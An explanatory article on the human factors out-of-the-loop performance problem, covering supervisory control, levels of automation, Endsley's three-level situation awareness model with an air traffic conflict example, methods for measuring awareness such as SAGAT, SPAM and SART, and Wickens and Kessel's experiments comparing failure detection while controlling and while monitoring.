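# Out-of-the-loop performance and loss of situation awareness under automation

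## What it means to be in or out of the control loop

People who supervise an automated system often respond to its failures more slowly, and less well, than people who were running the same system by hand. Human factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. They first encountered it in aircraft and industrial plants, and later in cars, but it can arise wherever someone has to monitor a machine, including an AI system, and step in when it fails. The usual explanation is that operators lose the skill of doing the task by hand and also lose situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defines as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding them, and projecting what they will do next. Neither part of this explanation is settled. Some experiments have found that people who only watch detect failures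 faster than people controlling the system by hand, and critics doubt that situation awareness explains anything.

### Hand flying and the autopilot

A pilot flying by hand wants to stay level at 10,000 feet, but the altimeter shows 9,950 and falling. The pilot decides to pull back slightly on the control column, does so, and looks at the altimeter again. The descent stops, the altitude creeps back up, and the pilot eases off the pull. Then the cycle of observing, deciding, acting and seeing the result starts over. Engineers call this a closed control loop because the result of each action is used to adjust the next one. In an open loop, the result has no such effect. For example, a toaster on a two-minute timer runs for two minutes however brown the bread is. The phrase "out of the loop" probably comes from this engineering vocabulary, according to Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) in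 *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*.

When the pilot switches on the autopilot and selects 10,000 feet, sensors measure the altitude, a computer compares it with the selected figure, and motors move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The machine now closes the control loop. The pilot can still read the altimeter but no longer works out corrections, makes them, or sees how the aircraft responds to their own inputs.

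Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, compared the information available to a person flying by hand with that available to a person monitoring an autopilot. The person flying has the display and proprioception, the sense of the position and effort of one's own limbs. They know what input they have just made and can check the aircraft's response against it. Someone monitoring the autopilot has only the display, and cannot easily tell whether a movement on it comes from an outside disturbance or from the autopilot's correction.

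Suppose ice builds up on the wings, so the aircraft needs steadily more nose-up elevator to stay level. A pilot flying by hand feels the pull getting heavier. With the autopilot on, the autopilot supplies the extra elevator, and the altimeter stays at 10,000 feet until the autopilot can no longer compensate and disconnects. Falling airspeed would be a clue, but only if the pilot checked it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same effect in industrial plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control.

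### Supervisory control and levels of automation

The operator is the person responsible for a system, whether they control it by hand or supervise its automation. A pilot flying by hand is in active control, while a pilot who watches the autopilot and must step in when needed is doing passive monitoring. An automation failure here means any event in which the automation stops, makes an error or meets a situation it cannot handle, so that a person must intervene. A takeover occurs when that person resumes control or decision-making.

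Most operators of automated equipment do more than watch, and the engineer Thomas Sheridan calls their job supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives the term a strict and a broad definition. In the strict one, a person sets the initial conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors (the motors, valves and other parts that act on the world). The broad one also includes computers that condense data into a summary display, or turn a general command into detailed actions, without closing a loop. The name comes from an analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions and leaves them to fill in the detail and report back in summary. Like a manager who relies on those reports, a supervisor who sees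 everything through the computer may not know whether the computer is closing a loop.

Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience. An airline crew plans a route, enters it in the flight management system (the computer that steers the aircraft along a programmed path), watches the aircraft follow it, and overrides the system if the aircraft strays. Supervisors monitor and make small adjustments from moment to moment, but they apply what they learn to planning only at long intervals. Taking over is part of the fourth step, but how ready a person is to do it depends a good deal on the earlier steps. A pilot who planned the route and entered it has some idea of what the aircraft should do next.

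Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, distinguish monitors from supervisors. A monitor waits for a critical event, such as a temperature needle passing its limit. A supervisor can also choose plans, set new goals and decide when to return to manual control. Kaber and Endsley add a third role, the passive information processor, who follows the decisions of a computer or another person and accepts or rejects them. In their view, people are ill-suited to all three roles.

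The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does. Endsley and Kaber (1999) point out in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that researchers had traditionally assigned each task to either the person or the machine. Their scale divides a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigns each function to the human, the computer or both. It has ten levels, from manual control to full automation. At the batch processing level, the person devises and picks the plan and the computer carries it out. With decision support, the computer also helps to propose options, but the person still chooses. The ninth level, where the human shares the monitoring and the computer does everything else, is confusingly called "supervisory control", although supervisors in Sheridan's sense do much more.

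### In, on and out of the loop

A pilot using autopilot falls at different points on such a scale for different tasks. The computer alone moves the elevator, but the pilot chose the altitude. Merat and colleagues describe driving as three nested loops. The innermost is steering and speed control, which happens over milliseconds to seconds. The next is planning and carrying out manoeuvres such as lane changes, which takes seconds to minutes, and the outermost is choosing the route. Automation can take over one loop and leave the driver in another.

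Merat and colleagues, members of a working group from Europe, North America and Japan, found that even the human factors specialists among them disagreed about what "the loop" was. Some earlier authors counted drivers as out of the loop once they gave up the wheel and pedals, while others counted only drivers who had stopped paying attention. The group based its definitions on both physical control and attention.

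| State | In physical control of the vehicle? | Monitoring the driving situation? |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes | Yes |
| On the loop | No | Yes |
| Out of the loop | No | No |
| Out of the loop | Yes | No |

The driver in the bottom row has both hands on the wheel but is not thinking about driving, so a person can be out of the loop without any automation. Monitoring requires the driver to understand how the situation will develop as well as watch it. The group also regards the states as regions on a continuum. For example, a car that steers itself but passes the steering forces back through the wheel keeps its driver partly in the loop.

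Other writers define these terms differently, which makes the literature awkward to read. An attentive pilot watching an autopilot is on the loop by the definitions above, yet Kaber and Endsley class all supervision and monitoring as out-of-the-loop performance. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) defines being on the loop as having the supervisory role, whatever the supervisor is attending to. Barshi, a NASA researcher and qualified airline pilot, gives the example of a coffee maker on a timer. Its owner is out of the loop and can sleep soundly without harm. An owner who had to supervise it overnight would need to know its sequence of states and be ready to step in, and would get little sleep. Barshi also counts airline dispatchers as out of the loop, even if they are wide awake and trying hard, when they receive flight plans from neural-network programs whose workings they mostly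 cannot see.

Passive monitoring is a role. The term "out of the loop" is best reserved for the condition of a person who no longer takes part in control and has lost track of what the system is doing, which monitoring may or may not cause. The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the slower or worse intervention that experimenters measure. Merat and colleagues also wanted to separate causes from consequences, but their advice on measurement partly blurs that distinction. They suggest that drivers who respond worse to an impending collision than in manual driving can be assumed to be out of the loop. The condition cannot explain a late response if that response is the evidence for it. They also call for direct measures of monitoring, including eye tracking, which offer an independent but imperfect check, since a driver can look at the road without taking it in.

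### The steps of an intervention

When the autopilot in the icing example disconnects, the pilot has to notice that something has failed, identify what it is, choose a response and carry it out. Renwick Curry and Eli Gai proposed a version of this sequence in 1976, consisting of detection, identification and corrective action. Gawron (2019) reviews it in *Is Something Wrong?*, along with failure-detection studies from 1965 to 2000. Corrective action is worth dividing into choosing a response and carrying it out, because a person can know the right response and still execute it badly.

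In practice, pilots can notice a failure without identifying it correctly. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron summarises, Vreuls and colleagues introduced autopilot failures while pilots flew final approaches. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 in which it pushed the aircraft off course at a quarter of a degree per second. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect the dead autopilot and 7.2 seconds to detect the slow push. Some pilots who noticed a failure misidentified the axis that had failed, disengaged the wrong one, or switched off the whole autopilot. A caution light reduced the number of misses, but a light that signals only that something is wrong leaves the pilot to identify the failure.

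The first step takes much longer when a failure is inconspicuous. In a 1997 simulator study of 24 pilots, which Gawron also covers, Beringer and Harris recorded first responses within 1.1 to 4.9 seconds when the aircraft suddenly rolled. When the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows pitch and bank, drifted slowly, first responses took 12.7 to 263 seconds. This variation could easily hide any difference between controlling and monitoring, so a fair comparison has to use the same failure in both conditions. It also has to stop timing at the same point. An experimenter who asks people to press a button when they detect a fault times only the first step, while one who waits until the system is stable again times all four, so their studies can report opposite results without contradicting each other.

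The middle steps draw on knowledge of the system's current state, which takes time to acquire. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manually controlled plants may come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process is doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way.

### From manual-control studies to the 1995 papers

In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers described the human operator with the same kind of equations they used for machines. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history of the field from 1940 to 1985, Sheridan (2020) singles out Duane McRuer and colleagues' 1965 insight that engineers should model the person and machine together, because people adapt to whatever they are controlling so that the combination behaves much the same. This work assumed that the person was in the loop, and automation raised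 the question of what would happen if the person left it. One of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" that Merat and colleagues found is in a patent filed in 1972 by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, for a system in which a computer could direct aircraft while "the controller could be left out of the loop".

A thesis by Micalizzi (1981), *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, records both sides of an argument, by then about two decades old, over whether people should actively control a system or monitor its automation. Supporters of active control expected human controllers to be more vigilant and to adapt faster when they had to take over from a failed automatic system. Opponents answered that a person freed from control has more capacity for other sources of information, and that machines could perform functions beyond human ability. Experiments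 had supported each side, and Micalizzi thought it was more useful to ask under what conditions each arrangement works better. Micalizzi also expected future supersonic and hypersonic aircraft to involve tasks that a human monitor could not take over after a failure.

The best-known statement of the problem is Bainbridge's 1983 paper, which argued that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate, including taking over control, while depriving them of the practice and current knowledge those tasks require. The field still lacked an account of the mental state of a person who had lost track of the situation. In 1995 Endsley published her theory of situation awareness and, with Esin Kiris, a paper that used it to explain the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Merat and colleagues credit the paper with Kiris, along with a 1997 paper by Kaber and Endsley, with first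 formalising the concept.

### The causes that Endsley and Kiris proposed

Endsley and Kiris attributed the out-of-the-loop problem to loss of skill and loss of situation awareness. They attributed the loss of situation awareness to vigilance and complacency, passive processing of information, and changed feedback. Endsley gave the same list in a later talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*. These causes do not all affect the same step of an intervention.

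Loss of skill most obviously affects the last step, carrying out the response. A pilot who seldom flies by hand may notice the failure at once and diagnose it correctly, but then fly the recovery clumsily. Bainbridge argued that the mental skills of diagnosis and planning also fade with disuse. If so, loss of skill would also impair identifying the failure and choosing a response.

Poor vigilance and complacency both make an operator slower to notice that the automation has failed. Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare events, and it tends to fail over a long watch. Complacency means checking the automation less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. The two look alike from outside because the operator misses the failure in both cases, but only the complacent operator has turned to something else instead of trying to watch.

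Passive processing could impair performance even when an alarm makes a problem easy to notice. People who follow a machine's decisions may understand the situation less well than people who make the decisions themselves, and so take longer to work out what has happened and what to do about it. Endsley and Kiris judged passive processing the most likely cause of the lower awareness in their experiment, which automated a navigation decision.

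Changed feedback means that the operator can no longer see, hear or feel some cues, such as the growing weight of the control column as ice builds up. This can delay both noticing a problem and identifying it. Designers can sometimes restore the missing cues while keeping the task automated, but they cannot do the same for lost skill.

All of these may contribute to a single bad takeover, so their effects are easier to separate in experiments than in accidents. Announcing every failure with an alarm removes most of the effect of poor vigilance, and testing people within an hour of training leaves little time for skill to fade. If those who had been monitoring still recover more slowly, passive processing and changed feedback become the most likely causes.

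## Endsley's three-level model of situation awareness

Most of the causes that Endsley and Kiris proposed work by reducing situation awareness (SA), so their explanation depends on how SA is defined and whether it can be measured separately from performance. Military aviators had valued something like SA since the First World War without agreeing on a definition. Lloyd Hitchcock, an air traffic control specialist, collected definitions for a 1993 conference whose proceedings were published as *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (Gilson, Garland and Koonce, 1994). One pair of researchers defined it as a pilot's knowledge of the surroundings in light of the mission's goals, another group as a skill, and one author as a "sixth sense".

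Endsley wanted a definition of situation awareness (SA) that would also work outside the cockpit. The definition published in 1988 has three levels. Level 1 SA is "the perception of the elements in the environment within a volume of time and ...", Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". The "elements" are whatever matters to the job, so a researcher has to list them separately for each job. A fighter pilot needs the positions of hostile aircraft, and a factory operator needs the backlog at each machine. The size of the "volume" also changes with the task.

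### Two aircraft on converging courses

An air traffic controller is watching two flights on radar. Flight A is heading east at 480 knots, level at 35,000 feet, and is 48 nautical miles short of a point where two routes cross. Flight B is heading north towards the same point at 360 knots and has 36 miles to go. It is climbing through 33,000 feet at 1,000 feet a minute and is cleared to 35,000. The controller must keep the two at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

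At Level 1, the controller perceives each flight's position, heading, speed and altitude, and sees that one flight is climbing. A controller who stopped there might not be concerned, since the flights are far apart and one is 2,000 feet below the other.

At Level 2, the controller understands what the facts mean together. The two routes cross, and the vertical gap is temporary because B has permission to climb to A's altitude. In a chapter in the 1994 proceedings, Endsley identifies this as the level where novices fall behind. They may read every figure as accurately as an expert and still fail to combine them.

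At Level 3, the controller projects the flights forward. A knot is one nautical mile an hour, so A covers 8 miles a minute and B covers 6. A will reach the crossing in 48 ÷ 8 = 6 minutes, and B in 36 ÷ 6 = 6 minutes. Their routes meet at a right angle, so they are now √(48² + 36²) = 60 miles apart, and the gap is closing at a steady 60 ÷ 6 = 10 miles a minute. B will level off at 35,000 feet well before the gap reaches the 5-mile limit. Unless someone intervenes, the flights will lose separation in 55 ÷ 10 = 5.5 minutes and collide half a minute later.

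A working controller would judge this from the radar picture instead of calculating it, but the projection is just as useful. The simplest remedy is to tell B to stop climbing at 34,000 feet, which it will otherwise pass in one minute. After that, the controller has to turn one of the flights or send B back down.

A mistake at Level 1 can make the projection wrong even when the reasoning is sound. Suppose the controller misreads B's speed as 460 knots. The controller would then project that B will reach the crossing in about 4.7 minutes, with A still more than 10 miles short of it, and that the flights will pass about 7 miles apart at their closest. The controller would therefore conclude that no action was needed.

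### How people build awareness with limited attention and memory

Endsley sketched this theory in the 1994 chapter and published it in full in 1995 as *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. In the theory, the senses first register simple properties such as colour, movement and closeness across the whole scene. The things that stand out then receive focused attention, which can deal with only a few items at a time, so nobody can study every aircraft in a busy sector at once. Endsley regards this as a major limit on SA that people may reach quickly in a complex environment. After they reach it, attending more to some elements may reduce their awareness of others. Endsley cites a 1989 study by Fracker in which pilots divided their limited attention among elements according to how much each contributed to success in the task.

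Working memory, which holds a small amount of information while a person uses it, is the other bottleneck. The controller has to keep track of both flights, combine that information with B's clearance and predict what will happen next. Someone doing this for the first time would have little capacity left for the rest of the sector.

Long-term memory helps experienced people work around the limits of attention and working memory. Their mental model, the lasting knowledge of how a system works, includes how jets climb and where routes cross. It also contains schemata, or remembered patterns for typical states of the system, such as a flight climbing into the path of crossing traffic. When a few cues on the display match a schema, the controller recognises the conflict without working it out. The schema also includes what usually happens next, so comprehension and projection take up very little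 working memory. A controller who hasn't checked an aircraft's speed can also use the mental model to fill the gap, by assuming the normal speed for that type. This saves attention and is usually right, but it can lead an expert to make a confident mistake.

Endsley's evidence for this came mostly from studies of expertise. Gary Klein had found that fire commanders rarely compared options consciously. They usually identified the kind of fire they faced, and a solution came to mind with the classification. De Groot's work on chess players suggested the same. These studies support the claim that experts recognise situations, but they did not test the arrangement of memory stores in Endsley's diagrams. Endsley presented the theory as a framework for describing SA and bringing together findings from several fields, a more modest aim than predicting how much awareness a given person will have.

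Some authors use "mental model" and "SA" interchangeably. The controller's knowledge of how jets climb is part of a mental model and lasts for years, while the knowledge that B is at 33,000 feet is part of SA and is out of date in seconds. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, similarly links the distinction between long-term and working memory to how fast the information changes.

Either a goal or an event can direct a person's attention. In goal-driven processing, a controller who wants to get aircraft B up to 35,000 feet looks for other traffic at that altitude. In data-driven processing, something on the display, perhaps a flashing alert, catches the controller's attention and may lead the controller to adopt a different goal. Endsley's theory requires people to alternate between the two, because they would miss unexpected events if they worked only from goals and would keep turning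 to the latest alert if they only reacted.

The theory also includes conditions that help or hinder all this:

- A heavy workload can leave too little attention for some of the traffic, and a very light one can leave the operator inattentive. SA does not simply follow workload, however, because a person can work hard and keep an excellent picture.
- Stress can narrow attention to a few central cues and lead people to settle on an interpretation early, although a little stress may sharpen attention.
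- A display that gives only speeds and positions leaves the controller to work out the conflict. Endsley advises designers to combine data into a form that supports Level 2, and to help with projection as well.

Automation differs from these because it changes what the person does with the information. Endsley warned as early as 1987 that this could weaken SA. If software detected the conflict and turned Flight A, the controller might see the turn without knowing the reason for it. The controller would also have more attention for other traffic, which is the benefit opponents of active control had claimed. The theory doesn't establish which effect is larger, so experiments are needed to find out.

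### Awareness, decisions and performance

Endsley uses "situation awareness" only for a state of knowledge and calls the process of acquiring it situation assessment. A controller assesses the situation by scanning the radar, and may become aware that aircraft A and B will conflict. Two controllers can scan the same display for the same length of time and end up knowing different things. Awareness still depends on what a controller has observed over time. A controller who has just sat down can read B's altitude at a glance but may have to watch for a while to see how fast it is climbing.

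Charles Billings, a specialist in aviation automation, adopted the same division in a commentary in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). He also used Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual SA. Ideal SA would match the real situation perfectly. Attainable SA is the most that a perfect observer could have with the information available, and actual SA is what the operator has. Billings suggested that if experts regularly fall short of attainable SA, either the system presents information badly or their training is at fault. If attainable SA is itself too low, the usual reason is that the designers left information out, sometimes to stop operators from interfering. Barshi's airline dispatchers are in a similar position.

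Endsley also separates awareness from the decision that follows it. Endsley's example is the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an airliner in 1988, killing everyone on board. On Endsley's reading of Klein's account, the crew's error was believing that the aircraft was hostile, not deciding to warn a hostile aircraft and fire if it ignored the warning. If so, clearer information about the aircraft's identity and altitude would have helped them more than practice in choosing between responses. Wickens agrees that SA should be kept distinct from choice and action. In practice, awareness and decisions affect each other, since goals direct attention, and a crew preparing to defend itself will look for signs of attack.

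Endsley treats SA as something that makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The controller might foresee the conflict but give the instruction to the wrong flight. Another controller might miss the conflict, which is then avoided because B's pilot asks to level off at 34,000 feet. How well measures of SA predict performance is a separate, disputed question. A slow takeover doesn't prove that awareness was lost, since lost skill can also cause one.

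### Do the levels form a sequence?

Critics have objected that the model describes people as working through fixed stages of taking in data, interpreting it, and then predicting. But operators often start from an expectation and look for data to check it. For example, when Flight B's pilot asks for a higher altitude, an experienced controller suspects a conflict before finding Flight A on the screen.

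In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley replied that this and other criticisms misread the model. In Endsley's view, the levels are increasing degrees of awareness, and a person need not complete one before starting the next. The controller's suspicion about A belongs to Level 3 and prompts a search for Level 1 data. People can also have some understanding and a usable projection when some Level 1 data are missing, because their mental model supplies likely values.

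Endsley's 1994 chapter gives some support to both sides. She called the levels "hierarchical phases", described perception as the first step, and said that people achieve projection through the other two levels, which a reader could fairly take for a sequence. A few pages later, however, she described how expectations and knowledge in memory direct attention and shape what people perceive, which a strict one-way sequence would not allow. Her reply is therefore a fair account of the theory as a whole. But if understanding guides perception, the levels are less useful for finding causes. A controller who wrongly believes that B will stay at 33,000 feet has no reason to keep checking its altitude, so a failure of comprehension will look like a failure of perception.

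### Classifying errors by level

Endsley used the levels to classify SA errors. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016) reproduce the categories in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, and the table applies them to the two flights.

| Level | Type of error | What might happen with Flights A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data not available | B's altitude does not appear on the display |
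| 1 | Data hard to detect or discriminate | The two flights' labels overlap |
| 1 | Failure to monitor or observe data | The controller is busy elsewhere and does not look |
| 1 | Misperception | The controller reads 360 knots as 460 |
| 1 | Memory loss | The controller forgets having cleared B to climb |
| 2 | Missing or incomplete mental model | A trainee does not know that the two routes cross |
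| 2 | Wrong mental model | The controller applies the separation rule for a different kind of airspace |
| 2 | Over-reliance on default values | B levels off at 33,000 feet every other day, so the controller assumes it will today |
| 3 | Missing or incomplete mental model | The controller understands the situation but cannot judge when the flights will meet |
| 3 | Over-projection of current trends | The controller expects B to keep its present rate of climb when it is about to slow |

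In 1996 Debra Jones and Endsley applied the scheme to reports in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential programme that NASA runs for pilots, controllers and others. They placed 76% of pilots' SA errors at Level 1, about 20% at Level 2 and about 3% at Level 3. The largest category, about 35% of all errors, was failure to monitor or observe available data.

The study of anaesthesia and critical care by Schulz and colleagues is a reason for caution in concluding that pilots mostly fail to notice things and seldom misunderstand them. Two experts examined 200 reports from a German incident database and found SA errors in 163 of them. They assigned 76 cases to perception, 63 to comprehension and 24 to projection. As shares of the SA errors, the basis also used for the aviation figure, these come to 47%, 39% and 15%. Doctors and pilots may well make different mistakes, but the totals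 also depend on how the experts counted. When errors at several levels were connected, they recorded only the most basic one. For example, if staff had not attached a pulse oximeter, the clip that measures oxygen in the blood, and so did not realise that a patient was short of oxygen, the case counted as perception alone. Any study that uses this rule will report more Level 1 errors and fewer at the higher levels.

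The experts also found the levels hard to tell apart. Before discussing the cases, they agreed 90% of the time on whether an SA error had occurred, but only 67% of the time on its level. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.69 for the first judgement and 0.48 for the second. This may be because some of the reports were ambiguous. In one, a nurse prepared ketamine at 50 milligrams per millilitre, the usual strength for sedation, when the patient's order was for 1 milligram per millilitre. The experts attributed this to over-reliance on a default value, a Level 2 error. But the nurse may equally have never read the order, which would be a Level 1 error, and a brief anonymous report doesn't give enough detail to tell which happened.

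The 76% figure is good evidence that missed information contributes to many reported incidents, but weaker evidence about why people missed it. It also does not compare pilots flying by hand with pilots monitoring automation.

### How SAGAT measures awareness

Experimenters who want to know what people are aware of at a given moment can't rely on incident reports, or on asking them afterwards, when they know how things turned out. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) asks them in the middle of the task instead. It works as follows:

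1. The researchers interview experienced operators about their goals, the decisions they make and the information each decision needs. They turn these needs into questions at all three levels.
2. Participants practise the task in a simulator, including a few of the interruptions.
3. During the real trial they do their normal job until the experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment they cannot predict.
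4. The displays go blank, so the participants cannot look anything up.
5. They answer a set of questions, often a random selection, about the situation at the moment of the freeze.
6. The simulation resumes where it stopped, and there may be further freezes later.
7. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's own record, or with an expert's judgement where the record contains no answer.

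If the experimenter froze the case of the two flights after one minute, suitable questions might be:

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is Flight B's altitude? | 34,000 feet |
| 1 | Is Flight B climbing, level or descending? | Climbing |
| 2 | Which flight has clearance to climb to the altitude of crossing traffic? | Flight B |
| 3 | Which flights will lose separation on their present clearances, and when? | A and B, in 4.5 minutes |

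The researchers decide beforehand how close an answer has to be. If they allow 300 feet either way, a controller who puts B at 34,200 feet is correct and one who answers 33,000 is wrong, probably because that was B's altitude a minute ago. The score for each question is the percentage of correct answers. If 18 of 24 controllers identify the coming conflict with one display and 12 of 24 with another, the scores on that question are 75% and 50%. Endsley recommends keeping the questions separate instead of adding them into one total, since a display can improve awareness of one thing and reduce awareness of another. Guessing can also raise scores, because someone who knows nothing about B's vertical movement still has a one in three chance of picking "climbing".

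The Level 3 question is awkward to score because a competent controller will prevent the conflict once the simulation resumes, so the researchers have to calculate the right answer, which is what would have happened without intervention. Hitchcock worried more generally that when a person's picture is compared with the experimenter's, the experimenter's choice of measurements may not be the only valid one. Even altitude can mean height above the ground or above sea level. This matters little for a question about altitude, but it is harder to dismiss when an expert decides what the situation "means".

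Freezing the task might also disturb it. Participants might memorise altitudes because they expect to be asked about them, or lose their place when the simulation resumes. Endsley tested the technique in two studies, reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), and concluded that the freezes did not interfere with participants' normal behaviour. That answers the objection for those simulations, but a task with longer or more frequent freezes would need its own check.

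Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, had 20 air traffic controllers watch re-creations of real operational errors, incidents in which a controller had let aircraft get too close together. The controllers reported on their awareness and workload at two points. They could only watch, so the study describes awareness during passive monitoring. Testing whether passivity reduces awareness also requires a group that controls the same traffic.

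### Live probes and self-ratings

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed, leaves the simulation running and the displays on. The controller gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready. The question might be which of two flights is higher. The main measure is how long the controller takes to answer correctly, and the delay before accepting the question is a measure of workload.

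SPAM counts knowing where to find information as part of awareness. A controller who can't recall an aircraft's altitude but knows exactly where to find it would fail a SAGAT question but answer a SPAM probe quickly. Both results are relevant to a takeover, because an operator whose automation has just failed has to act first on what they remember and soon afterwards on what they can find on the displays. SPAM avoids freezing the simulation, but it adds a second task while the first is still going on, and the question can draw attention to something the person had overlooked.

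The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed with aircrew, asks people to rate their own experience of a task, usually after they finish it. The full form has ten ratings from 1 to 7. Three cover the demands of the situation, such as its complexity and how quickly it changes. Four cover the attention people could supply, including their alertness and spare capacity, and three cover their understanding, including the quality of the information. The totals for each group are combined as SA = understanding − (demand − supply). A pilot with totals of 14 for understanding, 15 for demand and 16 for supply scores 14 − (15 − 16) = 15, on a scale from −14 to 46.

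SART takes little effort to administer and works in a real aircraft, where researchers cannot freeze the flight to ask questions. However, its score mixes awareness with workload, so a pilot's score can fall because the task became harder, even if the pilot still knew everything that mattered. It also depends on people knowing what they have missed. A controller who has overlooked Flight B may have had a calm few minutes and give high ratings for understanding and spare capacity, but a SAGAT question about B would reveal the gap.

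## Detecting a failure while controlling and while only watching

Engineers compared controlling with monitoring long before there was a test of situation awareness. They changed without warning how a steered system responded, and timed how long people took to notice. In 1969 L. R. Young reported that passive monitors took two to five times as long as active controllers to detect such changes. In 1975 A. R. Ephrath reported the opposite from simulated landings, where people noticed failures sooner, and missed fewer, on the part of the task they were only monitoring. Wickens and Kessel knew of no other direct comparisons when they began experiments at the University of Illinois to find out why the two studies disagreed.

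### What each role offers

Whether controlling a system or only watching it, a person detects a failure by comparing what the system is doing with what it would normally do. Someone in control, such as a pilot flying by hand, can also check the response against their own inputs, feel when those inputs have to change, and test a suspicion. If a car's steering seems less responsive than usual, the driver can move the wheel and see what the car does, while a passenger can only watch.

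The driver also corrects the fault, which can make it harder to notice. By turning the wheel a little further, perhaps without thinking about it, they keep the car in its lane, and the road ahead looks normal. The remaining evidence is mostly what they feel in their hands, and psychologists had found that people tend to rely on sight over the sense of limb position when the two conflict. Wickens and Kessel mention a 1966 report by J. D. McDonnell of people who adapted successfully to a change in the controls and never detected it. Steering also takes attention that the driver could otherwise spend looking for faults.

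A monitor has less to do and may get a clearer visual signal. If an autopilot keeps making the same inputs as before, the car runs wide and a monitor can see the error. An autopilot that compensates, like the one in the icing example, removes this advantage. Young's monitors also lacked it, because they watched a display controlled by another person, and the error shrank as that person adapted. Ephrath's monitors watched an autopilot that did not adapt. Part of the large gap Young found may therefore come from what the monitors were shown.

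### The first Illinois experiment

Wickens and Kessel had five students from flight training courses use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while random disturbances pushed the cursor off course. In half the trials, an autopilot did the steering and the students watched. Wickens and Kessel adjusted the autopilot's time delay for each student until its tracking error matched the student's own, so that differences in tracking error would not favor either role.

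The failure was a change in how the cursor responded to the stick. The stick's position affected both the cursor's speed, with weight 1 − *a*, and its acceleration, with weight *a*. Normally *a* was 0.3, and in a failure it jumped to 0.9. If someone holds the stick one unit to the right for *t* seconds, starting from rest and with no disturbance, the cursor moves (1 − *a*)*t* + *at*²/2 units. A three-second push therefore moves the cursor 3.45 units normally and 4.35 units after a failure.

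| | Normal (*a* = 0.3) | Failed (*a* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved after 1 second | 0.85 units | 0.55 units |
| Distance moved after 3 seconds | 3.45 units | 4.35 units |
| Speed at which the cursor keeps drifting once the stick is centred | 0.9 units a second | 2.7 units a second |

The failed system is sluggish at first and then hard to stop, so a person has to start slowing the cursor well before it reaches the target. Students pressed a trigger when they noticed the change. The system returned to normal over four seconds after the trigger press, or after six seconds without a response. No student had to diagnose the fault or recover from it, so the experiment timed only detection, the first step of an intervention.

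All five students were quicker to detect failures when they were controlling. They were also less accurate, and although Wickens and Kessel describe the difference as slight, the figures for individual students make it look larger. With no other task to do, the students caught an average of 48% of failures when controlling and 69% when monitoring, and each caught more when monitoring. They also gave slightly more false alarms as monitors, in 14% of the six-second intervals without a failure against 12% when controlling, which partly offsets the monitors' advantage on Wickens and Kessel's accuracy measure. A designer who needed faults caught at once would prefer these controllers, but one who could afford to wait might prefer the monitors.

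Wickens and Kessel attributed the controllers' faster detection to proprioception. Their recordings showed that controllers began moving the stick faster after a failure, before they reported it, and that faster movement went with slightly quicker detection. The timing also fits this explanation, since controllers' detections built up rapidly in the first second or two and then much more slowly, while monitors' detections built up at a steady rate that was higher than the controllers' later rate. If so, controllers get an early signal through their hands that soon fades, and by then their corrections have reduced the error on the screen.

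### Whether practice in one role helps in the other

The same students did both jobs, so anything they learned about the system by controlling it could also have helped them monitor it. Kessel and Wickens therefore repeated the experiment with separate groups in *The Internal Model*. The paper's abstract gives 16 subjects, but its method section gives 18. The correct number is almost certainly 18, because the abstract of the published version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), also gives 18 and the statistics fit three groups of six.

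The experiment ran for six consecutive days:

- The first group controlled the cursor for three days and then monitored the autopilot for three.
- The second group monitored first and then controlled.
- The third group monitored throughout, to show how much people improved through practice alone.

Each three-day session had one day of training and two of testing. Each day of testing had 15 trials of 150 seconds, with about five failures per trial.

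Kessel and Wickens combined speed and accuracy in a single score, which was 10 times the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve minus the detection time in seconds. This area measures how well a person tells failures from normal operation, and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. It takes false alarms into account, so nobody can do well by pressing the trigger constantly. Someone with an area of 0.90 who takes 3 seconds, for example, scores 9 − 3 = 6. The choice of 10, which Kessel and Wickens admit is somewhat arbitrary, means that a one-second delay lowers the score as much as losing 0.1 of the area.

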